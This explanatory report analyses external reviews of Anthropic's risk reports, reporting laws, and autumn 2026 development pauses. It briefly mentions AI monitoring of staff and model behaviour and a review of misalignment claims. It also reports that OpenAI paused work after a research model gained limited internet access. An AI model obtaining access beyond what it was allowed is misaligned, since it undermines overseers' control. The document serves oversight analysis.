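METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026, under terms that varied a good deal. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
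|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment, October 20 | The internal version of the risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Pace of AI research, November 5 | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

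Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review, and its feedback led only to small changes. But readers can't tell from a published review how often a veto has blocked others. The November terms were better in this respect, because METR could reveal whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Access was still voluntary, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

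These reviews found real problems. METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But that review came out on May 8, about ten weeks after the report, and the review of the August report took almost twelve. By May, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than the one under review. Outside reviews this slow can correct the record, but they come too late to warn that a level is being crossed.

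Anthropic's policy requires outside review in some cases, but the rule for redacted reports applies only to "highly capable" models, which for AI research means models that Anthropic has determined to be past the threshold. So Anthropic has to declare a crossing before anyone has to check whether it was right not to declare one earlier. Even the November declaration may not be enough to require a review, because it rests on future models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially independent trustees that elects some of the company's directors, can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report.

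### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Both require companies to describe how they assess severe risks and to report incidents by set deadlines.

| Event | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
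| New model | Public report by the time of release | Report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market |
| Serious incident | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Change to the company's safety framework | Publication within 30 days, with reasons, if the change is material | Updated version to the AI Office within five business days |
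| Capability level crossed | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |

The last row matters most for a gradual crossing. The 15 days can be counted from the date a model is stolen or someone dies, but a research programme that slowly doubles its pace has no such starting date.

One provision of SB 53 could help by requiring developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This covers models such as Model 2 that are never released to the public. But the summaries are confidential, and the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could find that the pace of its research has doubled without finding such a risk.

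The EU code calls for developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far. These forecasts suit a threshold like Anthropic's, which can be met on the basis of what the company expects. But the main report is due only when a model goes on the EU market, so a model used only internally could speed up research for months before then. The code also calls on developers to use independent evaluators in many cases, so outside checks depend less on a company's goodwill.

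A small addition to either set of rules would close much of the gap. Developers could have to report within, say, 15 days when their own central estimate comes within 10% of a threshold, whether or not they think they have crossed it. Anthropic's private estimate in the summer of 2026 would probably have triggered this requirement. The public could receive only the estimate, while regulators also receive the method in confidence. A company could still avoid reporting by choosing a lower estimate, but it would have a date-stamped figure to defend if an outside reviewer disagreed.

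### What a declaration changes

Anthropic's May 2025 decision came with safeguards for a specific model, but the declaration of November 2026 named no model and activated no particular safeguard. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

The policy does contain plans for highly capable AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, do ambitious security research, and attack its own safeguards, aiming to find more weaknesses than its outside bug-hunters do. These plans address a danger Anthropic describes in the filing, that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of its research. The policy also has stricter recommendations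 for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's promise to delay development is similarly limited, because it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. OpenAI is close behind, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having to delay anything. This has the advantage of making it easier for the company to declare a crossing honestly, but it also means that earlier detection alone would not have led to much earlier protection.

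The companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026 for various reasons. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the same month it issued its cybersecurity warning about Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI paused this work because a research model had gained limited internet access. Incidents are easier to act on than gradual trends because nobody has to agree on a baseline first.

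Twenty days after Anthropic's declaration, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when the prospectus seemed to rule out Anthropic slowing down alone.

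As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new internal model arrives every eight weeks, researchers will spend a quarter of their time using the previous one. The delay directly slows the feedback loop in which better models speed up research, but it removes only the newest model's added benefit, and only for those two weeks.

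In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay of at least 42 days. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, so the model that starts training in January can use whatever the company learns before then. Anthropic's competitors have not promised to wait.
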